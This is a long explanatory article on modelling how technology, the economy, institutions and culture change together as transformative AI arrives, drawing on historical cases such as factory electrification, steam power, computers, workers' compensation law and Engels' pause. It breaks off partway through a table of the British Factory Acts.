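# Modelling technical, economic, institutional and cultural change together in the transition to transformative AI

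## What does it mean to model technology, the economy, institutions and culture together?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of it follow one quantity, such as the computing power used to train AI systems or the growth rate of the economy, and assume the rest of society stays as it is today. During the industrial revolution, machines, factories, company law, schooling and ideas about work all changed at different speeds, and each change altered the conditions for the others. A smaller body of research tries to follow technical, economic, institutional and cultural change in one framework. The researchers come from economics, climate research, sociology and mathematics, and they often use the same words, including "transformative", to mean different things.

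### Two definitions of transformative AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a lot to judgment and added a more detailed definition, under which a system qualifies if it could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. A system also qualifies if it could perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of world wages as of 2016, or if it is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition.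 Only the test about jobs and wages can be applied without also judging what counts as a revolution.

*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) compares industrialisation with the transition to AI by asking which input to production is scarce. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce input, and its supply limited how many people an economy could feed. Afterwards, people could keep building more machines, labour became the scarce input, wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies eventually grew about twentyfold. AI that could do human work would end the scarcity of labour by making it something factories can produce.

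The comparison does not specify how fast the change must be. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) attributes to Karnofsky the further condition that the transition be much faster than the earlier ones, but his own wording sets no pace. In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), released a statement on AI and the economy that warned of a change larger and far quicker than the industrial revolution (reproduced in Forbes, 2026). For anyone modelling courts or schools, the pace matters as much as the size. The comparison is also vague about size. *Defining unpacking transformative AI* notes that some writers use the term for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others use it only for change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

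A multiple of productivity growth is more precise. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in the United States, proposed such a definition. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, transformative AI is AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. In a common textbook form,

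Y = A Kᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, α a number between 0 and 1, and A total factor productivity. If A has been growing at 1 percent a year, it doubles in about 70 years. At 3 to 5 percent a year it doubles in 14 to 23.

This definition leaves out things that do not appear in output, such as who holds power, whether people have work, and what they believe. It can also miss some economic change. If machines replace workers and statisticians count the machines as capital, K and output can grow very fast while A hardly changes.

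The two definitions classify even the industrial revolution differently. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), a paper that adds AI to a model of the climate and the economy, uses estimates for England in which the age of steam raised productivity growth from about 2 percent to 5 percent per decade. That is an increase by a factor of 2.5, which is below the threshold of three. The paper's figures for the jump in annual growth are also below three, at 2.24 times for 1870 to 1914 and 2.08 times for the digital era, though the latter is hard to reconcile with the productivity slowdown that rich countries recorded after the early 1970s. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal presumably have modern averages in mind, and tripling a modern growth rate is a much bigger jump than multiplying a pre-industrial one by 2.5. Other economists use an even higher threshold. The 2024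 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mentions 30 percent annual growth in output, about ten times the average of the industrial age. Two forecasters who expect the same economy can therefore disagree about whether "transformative AI" will arrive by 2040.

### Four kinds of change

Technical change is change in what machines can do and at what cost. A modeller can measure it by the best available system's score on a fixed set of professional tasks. Economic change is change in how people produce, earn and spend, and one measure is the share of all working hours spent in a given occupation. Institutions are the rules and bodies that organise collective life, such as laws, regulators, courts, schools and professions. One measure of institutional change is the institutional lag, the number of years between a technical change and the matching change in rules. Culture consists of the norms, beliefs,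 values and habits that people learn from one another. Surveys can capture some of it, such as the share of people who would accept a machine's work without a human check.

Institutions and culture are the least measured of the four. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists seven groups of indicators for following transformative AI, from computing power and benchmark scores to interest rates, market concentration and the distribution of income. All seven measure technology or the economy, and none tracks how fast legislatures, courts or professions respond, or what the public will accept.

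The four also overlap. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) treats markets, bureaucracies and elections as technologies, since each condenses a mass of scattered information into something people can act on, such as a price or a vote count. It places large AI models in the same family, along with writing and print. If this is right, the release of a new language model is both a technical and a cultural event, and a modeller who treats it only as a technical one will miss part of its effect. The paper also claims that it is a mistake to think of such models as agents. That claim looks weaker now that firms test and sell AI systems as agents for long pieces of office work, but the overlap between technology and culture does not depend on it.

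### One example: accounting

Suppose an AI system could do most accounting work. The technical change is already under way. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that Mercor, a company that builds tests of AI systems, made with the finance-software firm Ramp. It tests AI agents on the month-end books of ten simulated companies. The agents have to reconcile contradictory files, apply company-specific rules and carry figures correctly from one step to the next, and a single dropped figure can lead to a wrong entry. The best score on the leaderboard of Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is 71.5 percent. Ramp sells AI software to accountants, so it has a commercial interest in the benchmark, and a score on simulated books does not measure the share of real accounting work that AI could take over. Still, the tasks are close to what accountants do each month.

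Firms then have to find a use for it. According to *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams* (2026), from the chartered accountants' body ICAEW, finance departments mostly want agents for the month-end close, for spotting anomalies and for retrieving policies and past decisions. MIT Sloan reports a study by Choi and Xie in which accountants who used AI software closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and moved about 8.5 percent of their time (roughly three and a half hours of a forty-hour week) from data entry to other work. The firms that adopted the software may already have been better run, so the software may not explain the whole difference. A full reorganisation would go much further, with fewer trainees, fees for finished accounts instead of hours, and senior staff whose main job is to review the software's output.

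Licensing and liability rules limit how far a firm can take this. In many countries only a licensed accountant or firm may sign a statutory audit, so a system that could do the whole audit would still need a person to sign it. If the accounts are wrong, a court must decide whether the accountant, the client or the software supplier pays, and until courts or legislators settle this, insurers will find the risk hard to price. The rules also shape the supply of accountants, because a profession that requires years of supervised junior work will find it harder to train people when software does that work.

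The last factor is public trust, which may decide the outcome. Lenders, investors and tax officials rely on accounts that they cannot check. If they trust machine-made accounts, clients will ask for the cheaper product and press for looser rules. One large fraud that the software missed could make them distrust it, and legislators would probably follow. Firms would then buy less of the software, leaving its makers with less money to improve it. Public trust therefore affects the technology in turn, with a different delay at each step. A software update takes weeks, a reorganisation takes years, and a change in professional law often takes longer.

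### Williamson's four levels

The economist Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, sorted social life into four levels according to how quickly each one changes.

| Level | What it contains | Time for change | Accounting equivalent (not Williamson's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embeddedness | Norms, customs, traditions, religion | Centuries or millennia | The expectation that a person answers for the accounts |
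| 2. Institutional environment | Constitutions, laws, property rights, the branches of government | Decades or centuries | Licensing and liability law |
| 3. Governance | Contracts, firms and other ways of organising transactions | A year to a decade | How a firm divides work between staff and software |
| 4. Resource allocation | Prices and quantities | More or less continuous | The fee for a month's bookkeeping |

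Each level constrains the one below it. Effects also run upwards, and Williamson drew these as dashed arrows but wrote that he would mainly neglect them. He states his durations as rough orders of magnitude, without estimating them, and he names exceptions. A war, a coup or a financial crisis can briefly allow a country to rewrite laws that had stood for generations, although he adds that governments often waste the chance.

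The top level needs care when the subject is AI. Williamson had religion and custom in mind there. Public trust in a particular product belongs to culture too, and a scandal can destroy it in a week. A modeller who gives all of culture one slow timescale will get the norm about right and the reaction to the scandal badly wrong. (Sociologists have a name for the slower kind of delay, cultural lag.)

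Williamson's scheme has no level for technology. He raises it only after describing the four levels, remarking that technical and organisational innovation work in tandem and that economists need ways to treat them together. Forecasts of AI, by contrast, tend to contain a lot about technology and very little about levels 1 and 2.

### Variables, feedback and coupling

Every model takes some quantities as given, called exogenous variables, and works out others, called endogenous variables. Growth theory has treated technology both ways. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that older growth models took the state of technology as given, and that output per person in them stops growing once the economy has caught up with it. From the 1980s, endogenous growth theory built models that work out the state of technology themselves. In these models, researchers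 produce ideas that other researchers can use at no extra cost to produce more ideas.

Variables that look exogenous are often affected by the change being modelled. For example, one proposed marker of transformative AI is the ability to do 80 percent of human tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object in their 2024 draft that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, so automation changes the list of tasks that forecasters use to measure it.

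That is a case of feedback, a chain of causes that returns to the variable it started from. Reinforcing feedback strengthens the first change, as when better accounting software earns money that pays for further improvements. Balancing feedback weakens it, as when wide use of the software leads to a scandal, and the scandal leads to restrictions. Which of the two dominates can depend on delays, since the outcome is different if the software spreads for ten years before the first restriction rather than six months.

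Coupling means joining models so that the output of one becomes an input of another. One-way coupling would take a forecast of benchmark scores and feed it into a model of the job market. In two-way coupling the revenue from the job-market model would also flow back as research money and change the benchmark forecast. In symbols, let T, E, I and C stand for the state of technology, the economy, institutions and culture. A fully coupled model has an equation for the rate of change of each:

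dT/dt = f₁(T, E, I, C)
dE/dt = f₂(T, E, I, C)
dI/dt = f₃(T, E, I, C)
dC/dt = f₄(T, E, I, C)

Economists can say a fair amount about f₂. For f₃ and f₄ there is little agreement even on which units to use.

### The main types of model

A growth model describes a whole economy with a few equations for output, capital, labour and technology, like the one above. It is good at long-run totals but has no natural place for a court or a survey. System dynamics represents a system as stocks, such as the number of qualified accountants, and the flows that fill and drain them, with explicit feedbacks and delays. An agent-based model simulates many individual firms or people, each following simple rules, such as buying the software once three competitors have it, and the modeller observes the resulting pattern. A game-theoretic model contains a few players, such as a developer and a regulator, each choosing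 the best response to what the others will do. A written scenario is a dated story about how events might unfold. It can easily include all four kinds of change, but no equations keep its figures consistent with one another.

Forecasters already compare results from these different types. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by the AI developer Anthropic, includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. It compares that case with growth-model scenarios by Korinek and Suh, a model by Davidson that derives AI progress from computing power, GATE (an integrated assessment model, which joins modules from several disciplines) and the written scenario *AI 2027*. Agreement among these results would be weaker evidence than agreement between measurements, because some authors calculated their numbers and others wrote them into a story.

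### What holding institutions fixed does to a forecast

Holding institutions fixed means replacing the equation for I with a constant. The model then forecasts how the economy would develop if institutions did not respond. Korinek and Suh's scenarios show how much can depend on this condition. In these scenarios, transformative AI is assumed to arrive in 5 or 20 years, and by Korinek's account output then grows more than tenfold while wages collapse. The calculation shows what automation and capital accumulation would do under those assumptions, but not whether a parliament would let wages collapse without taxing, restricting or redistributing anything.

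Some authors state the condition openly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between AI capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and expect the three to follow different timelines. They largely assume that current trends in investment and improvement will continue. They note that public backlash and regulatory intervention, among other things, could break those trends, but they don't develop that case.

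There is a good reason for this. Every model simplifies, and most professional law doesn't change over two or three years, so treating it as constant introduces little error. (The condition that justifies this is called timescale separation.) But AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* points out that the further economists take a model from the setting they built it for, the less sure they can be that its simplifications are still harmless. Fixed institutions are a good example. Hardly anyone will ask for a new law if accounting software saves each firm a few hours a week, but if it puts most accountants out of work within five years, unchanged licensing rules are one of the least likely parts of the forecast.

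## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Electricity is economists' standard case for studying how long an economy takes to absorb a new technology. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1881, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s. Computers seemed to be following the same course when the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989,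 when offices were adopting computers.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs what happened inside American factories from the reports of engineers who were there. Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove the whole plant. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and estimates from the time suggest they used a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, production stopped.

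From about 1883, manufacturers began to replace the steam engine with an electric motor but left the shafts and belts in place. One large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In big plants steam was still cheaper, so the early buyers were mostly textile, clothing and printing firms that wanted clean rooms and a steady speed.

In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors for perhaps 40 separate shops. A manager could now shut down one shop while the others kept running, or build a new wing at right angles to the old building. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost.

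The larger gains came from "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. It was an unimpressive way to save energy. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive, and installation usually cost more. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could move through the space belts had occupied, a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room, and roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings and probably describe the better plants. The superintendent of a locomotive works told the same audience that he would have installed motors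 even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

Engineers knew this in 1901, but the gains did not appear in the productivity figures until the 1920s, partly because the old factories still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that it did not pay to scrap a serviceable plant, so owners added motors to what they had and saved the full redesign for the next new building. The machines also had to change. Toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to individual motors. Electricity supply was a further obstacle. By Devine's figures, manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of factory motor capacity themselves in 1909, while utilities supplied 57 percent in 1919. Utilities' prices fell substantially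 in real terms only after 1914–17, partly because the utilities had escaped regulation by individual towns. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric recommended group drive for many uses.

### What the figures for the 1920s show

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the history of electrification to answer Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. An observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations, electric light had reached 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power. Both took about two more decades to reach 50 percent.

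The table shows the electrified share of factory power alongside two measures of productivity. The figures come from Devine, except the 1889 share, which comes from David.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
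| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade. Output per hour rose by 12 percent in the first decade and by 72 percent in the second, so the spread of motors cannot by itself explain the timing. Firms changed how they used motors in the 1920s, and David found that the productivity surge was associated with motors that drove individual machines.

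David also estimated the size of the effect. According to an unsigned online summary of his 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, manufacturing productivity grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the decade before, and he tied roughly half of that increase, 2.5 points, to these motors. The estimate rests on a comparison across industries, in which productivity growth rose more in those that installed more of the motors. Some of the causation may run the other way, because a booming industry builds new plants and puts new motors in them.

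There is also a simple mathematical reason to expect the largest gains late. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of production by a fraction s, and a share x of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − s·x, and it falls at the rate

s · (dx/dt) / (1 − s·x)

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, usually follows an S-shaped curve. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, dx/dt is greatest when x is one half. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so cost falls fastest slightly past the halfway mark, at 53 percent when the saving is 20 percent. David makes the general point without calculating a figure, and only to argue that nobody should expect the biggest gains at the start.

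David and Wright show that total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, with 13 of 14 major industry groups speeding up. They give electricity only part of the credit. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial labour had become 50 to 70 percent more expensive in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong new reason to use it better. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016), agree that productivity rose across manufacturing in that decade but conclude that electricity does not explain why the gains were so broad. This is a serious challenge to David, because a general-purpose technology would be expected to produce broad gains.

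Productivity gains outside the factory were small. Field (2006) estimates in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* that manufacturing contributed 83 percent of total factor productivity growth in the private nonfarm economy between 1919 and 1929.

### Steam was slower still, for a different reason

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measures steam's later contribution to British productivity growth using growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. For each period, Crafts multiplied the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines by the growth in steam horsepower per worker, then added the saving from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, engines earned 2.2 percent of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, contributing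 0.09 percentage points. Cheaper power added 0.05. He used the same method for railways.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to measured growth during the years usually called the industrial revolution. Water still supplied as much power as steam in 1830. One steam horsepower cost a Manchester textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell only with high-pressure engines, to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

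Steam power was delayed mainly because the engine was too expensive for most of its possible users for sixty years. Factories did not need a new layout to adopt it. Devine finds that in the United States the change from water to steam brought nothing like the reorganisation that came with electricity. Only electricity is therefore good evidence that organisations adapt slowly, although people often cite steam as well. The delay with steam is evidence that early versions of a technology can be poor.

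Crafts's method leaves out spillovers, the gains a technology brings to firms that did not pay for it. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been important afterwards, when steadier engines let manufacturers work at a larger scale and steamships cut the cost of trade. Counting them would raise steam's total contribution to productivity and make the delay look longer.

### Computers

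On the same accounting, computers added more to productivity growth than steam did, even early on. Crafts uses American figures from the economists Oliner and Sichel, in which information and communications technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's contribution in its best period. By his rough estimate, a little under 0.2 points of that comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. He suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of computers so soon.

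David nevertheless found close parallels with the factory. Computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8 percent in 1990. When Solow made his remark, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had at the start of the twentieth century. Many firms used personal computers as terminals for the company mainframe, much as mill owners had used motors to turn the old shafts. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, including training, support and repairs. David also criticized the product itself. In the 1980s flexible personal computers replaced machines built for particular tasks, such as dedicated word processors, and users got a stream of new features to learn instead of a better way of doing their work.

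Labour productivity growth did eventually rise, from 1.36 percent a year in 1974–90 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001 in Oliner and Sichel's figures. The contribution of computing and communications rose from 0.68 to 1.79 points, of which 1.02 came from buying more equipment and 0.77 from efficiency gains in the industry that made it. Gains from reorganising firms should appear at least partly in total factor productivity in the rest of the economy, but its contribution fell from 0.61 points in 1991–95 to 0.47 in 1996–2001. Cheaper chips therefore explain these figures at least as well as reorganisation does.

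### Why makers and users wait for each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, proposed a theory of the delay. As David and Wright quote them, general purpose technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions", and users have to invent the rest. Improvements to the technology and to its uses encourage each other. For example, a better motor makes it more profitable to design a lathe around it, and better lathes increase demand for motors, which makes it more profitable to improve the motor.

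But neither side collects the whole benefit of its own work. Suppose that redesigning a lathe costs 10, earns the lathe maker 8 and brings the motor maker 5 in extra sales. The redesign is worth 13 in total, but the lathe maker would lose 2 on it, so it does nothing. Without suitable lathes, the motor maker puts off its own improvements, and the technology advances too slowly for both firms even though each is acting sensibly.

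Sometimes one company is large enough to break the deadlock. Steam turbines made electricity cheap only at large scale, so utilities needed many more customers before the turbines would pay for themselves. Devine reports that in 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, explained why output might slow down before it speeds up. In their model, a new general-purpose technology is useless until inventors have developed enough components to go with it. Meanwhile, people move from production into development, and output drops. Once there are enough components, producers switch to the new technology and output climbs past its old level. The slowdown depends on the assumption that development draws people away from making goods. The arrival dates of new technologies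 are exogenous, so the model cannot help forecast them. Formal research also employs only a few percent of the workforce in rich countries, so moving some more people into it would barely reduce national output. Reorganisation inside ordinary firms could involve far more people.

### The productivity J-curve

David explains that national accounts include the wages of people who are learning or reorganising the work, but do not count the resulting know-how as something the firm has produced. This omission does not distort the statistics while the amount of know-how produced stays in proportion to output, but it does when a new general-purpose technology makes that amount grow faster than output.

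*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the error in measured productivity. Suppose a firm turns inputs worth 100 into output worth 100 every year. One year it moves some staff from their normal work to reorganising around new software, and it sells only 95. The missing 5 has gone into an asset, the new way of working, which adds 1 to output in each later year.

| | Official output | Official inputs | Official productivity | Output, counting the asset | Inputs, counting the asset | Productivity, counting the asset |
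|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Year of reorganisation | 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Each later year | 101 | 100 | 1.01 | 101 | 101 | 1.00 |

The firm's productivity never changes, but official figures show it falling by 5 percent and then rising by 6.3 percent in a single year. The firm gave up 5 once for an asset that yields 1 a year, so the official gains take five years to make up for the loss. A graph of the error in the official figures dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in a J shape. If the asset added 3 a year while its services still cost only 1, productivity would really have risen, but the official figures would exaggerate the rise.

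When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson counted the unrecorded assets that accompany computers and software, they estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure. In terms of the example, the country as a whole was still putting more into reorganisation than it was getting back. They inferred the size of these assets from share prices. If investors pay far more for a company with a lot of software than its recorded assets are worth, the difference may reflect unrecorded know-how. It may also reflect monopoly profits or overvalued shares, in which case the estimate is too high.

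Even at face value, the correction is too small to resolve Solow's puzzle. Spread over forty years, 15.9 percent comes to a little under 0.4 percentage points a year, whereas productivity growth had slowed by 1.4 points after 1966. David had already warned against blaming the whole puzzle on the statistics, because productivity was also disappointing in industries whose output is easy to measure.

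### Objections to the historical pattern

Three technologies are a small sample. Economists have proposed longer lists of general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, but David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions.

The cases are also a biased sample, because a technology gets onto the list only if it eventually transformed the economy. Nuclear power might have been on it too if it had become "too cheap to meter", as its promoters said it would. A sample of successes can show how long the gains took to arrive, but not how often a disappointing technology later succeeds. This makes it easy to excuse any technology that has not yet raised productivity by saying that its gains are still to come. David is more careful than many who cite him, and says that the dynamo was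 a reason not to give up on computers in 1990, never a prediction that a surge would follow.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. Crafts's 2003 working paper gives about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts steam's peak about a hundred years after Watt. Counting from the early 1840s, when a new boiler made high-pressure steam economical for textile mills, shortens the delay to between 10 and 30 years. Electricity's delay is about 17 years if counted from 1902, by which time, according to David, engineers had most of the parts of a general supply system in place. For computers, the delay is some 45 years from the first commercial machines and 25 from the microprocessor. The choice of dates can therefore support either the claim that delays are getting shorter or the claim that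 they are not. Crafts concluded in a later article that the delay was substantial only for steam and electricity.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that the dynamo's timetable is irrelevant to computers because the price of computing falls much faster than the price of electricity ever did. David answered with estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93 and that of electric power by 7.0 percent a year in 1899–1948. He admitted that these periods are hard to compare, and in 1892–1902, which he considered the matching early years, the price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year. Triplett also thought the computer figure was too low, and he probably has the stronger argument on prices. But David's main reply concerns delays that cheaper electricity did little to shorten. The price of electricity fell for decades while manufacturers waited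 for old buildings to wear out, for toolmakers to redesign their machines and for engineers to learn how to lay out a factory.

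## How did institutions and culture change with earlier technologies?

Factories took decades to adapt to electric motors, and laws and customs have often taken as long to adapt to machines. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay cultural lag in 1922. He distinguished material culture, the physical things people use, from adaptive culture, the customs, beliefs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to those things. He thought material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows, sometimes many years later. In the meantime, people live under rules suited to conditions that no longer exist.

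### Ogburn's measurement of a lag

Ogburn's main case was American law on industrial accidents. He described the old conditions and the old rules, showed that they fitted each other tolerably well, and then did the same for the new conditions and the new rules. He also had to show that the old rules worked worse under the new conditions than the new rules did. Then he dated the change in conditions and the change in rules, and calculated the time between them.

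When people made most goods by hand, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue the employer for negligence. Machines made accidents common. One estimate for 1913 was 25,000 deaths and 700,000 injuries that disabled someone for at least four weeks. Lawsuits were a poor way to compensate the injured. In a New York study of 902 accidents, 44 percent of the injured received nothing, and legal expenses took 10 to 50 percent of what courts awarded. Workmen's compensation laws replaced the lawsuit with an almost automatic payment based on the injury, and gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents.

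Ogburn dated the legal change to 1915, by which time 22 states had workers' compensation laws in force, up from five at the start of 1912. By January 1922, 42 of the 48 states had them. The material change was harder to date because nobody had counted early accidents, so he estimated them. He applied a death rate of about 1 per 1,000, calculated from figures for 1913, to the roughly 3.5 million men and boys who worked in American industry, transport and trade in 1870. This gave 3,500 deaths that year and, at the later ratio of thirty long disabilities to each death, about 100,000 serious injuries. He judged that this was enough to need a compensation law, even if the true rates were half as high, and that the need might go back to 1850. That put the lag between the material and legal changes at 45 to 65 years.

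The date of 1870 is the weak point, because it depends on how many deaths a country should tolerate before it changes its law. Ogburn used the same death rate for 1870 as for 1913, so deaths in his calculation rise only with the number of workers. Someone who set the threshold at 10,000 deaths a year would date the need for a new law to 1900, when there were 10 million such workers, and would find a lag of 15 years.

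### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (pay adjusted for changes in prices) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

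Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. The new techniques needed mills and machines, and the growing towns needed houses. Employers could do little to make up for missing capital with extra labour, so the return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come out of profits and rents. Allen estimated the relation as

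I/Y = 0.196 φK + 0.138 φT

where I/Y is the share of national income that goes into investment, φK the share that goes to profits and φT the share that goes to land rents. If profits and rents each take a fifth of income, investment is 6.7 percent. If profits take 40 percent and rents 10, it is 9.2 percent. The shift towards profits thus paid for the capital that the new techniques required, and once there was enough of it, wages rose in line with productivity. Rapid population growth made the wait longer, since there were more people to equip. When Allen removed that growth from his simulation, the pause almost disappeared.

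Allen's model leaves out parliament, trade unions and schools. Its wages recover because capital accumulates, so the rise in pay after 1840 is not by itself evidence that institutions had adapted. Allen fitted the division of income only to 1770 and 1860, so the timing in between is a fair test of the model, though a model that included unions might also pass it.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's 46 percent by the same method and got 39 percent. Wage estimates are in dispute and differ much more. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?* (2018), used the pay of workers hired by the year, because calculating yearly income from daily wages requires knowing how many days people worked. Crafts compares their result with others, including one by the economic historian Gregory Clark.

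| Estimate | Rise in the real wage, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein, which Allen quotes | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

There is hardly a pause to explain with either of the last two. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them, but he objects to Allen on other grounds. Britain made cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, while its workers spent much of their pay on food and rent. Their wages therefore grew faster relative to the prices of what the country produced than to the prices of what they bought. From 1770 to 1840, wages rose 39.8 percent on the first measure and 27.1 percent on the second, while output per worker rose 43.9 percent.

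Only wages measured against the prices of output show how employers and workers divided the proceeds. Using this measure, Crafts finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 59.2 percent in 1840, whereas Allen has it falling to 49 percent. Profits grew, but at the expense of landlords. Living standards probably lagged behind output, though by less than Allen's well-known pair of figures suggests, and it is doubtful that labour's share fell at all.

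Averages also hide the people who lost most. According to figures Crafts cites, handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770. Mechanical spinning at first made their work more valuable, and their pay reached 276 pence in 1805, but by 1830 the power loom had brought it back to 75. O'Connor adds in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* that many of the bitterest conflicts of the time were over working hours, health and child labour, which wage series don't measure.

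### The Factory Acts and mass schooling

Richard Arkwright began his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771, a convenient starting date for the factory system. Parliament later regulated hours and child labour in mills through a series of laws called the Factory Acts.

| Year | What the law did | Years after Cromford |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours a day | 31 |
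| 1819 | Barred children under nine from cotton mills | 48 |
| 1833 | Covered most textile mills and created four inspectors | 62 |
| 1847 | Set a ten-hour day for women and under-18s in textile mills | 76 |
| 1870 | Set up local boards to build schools where there were too few | 99 |
| 1880 | Made school attendance compulsory up to the age of ten | 109 |

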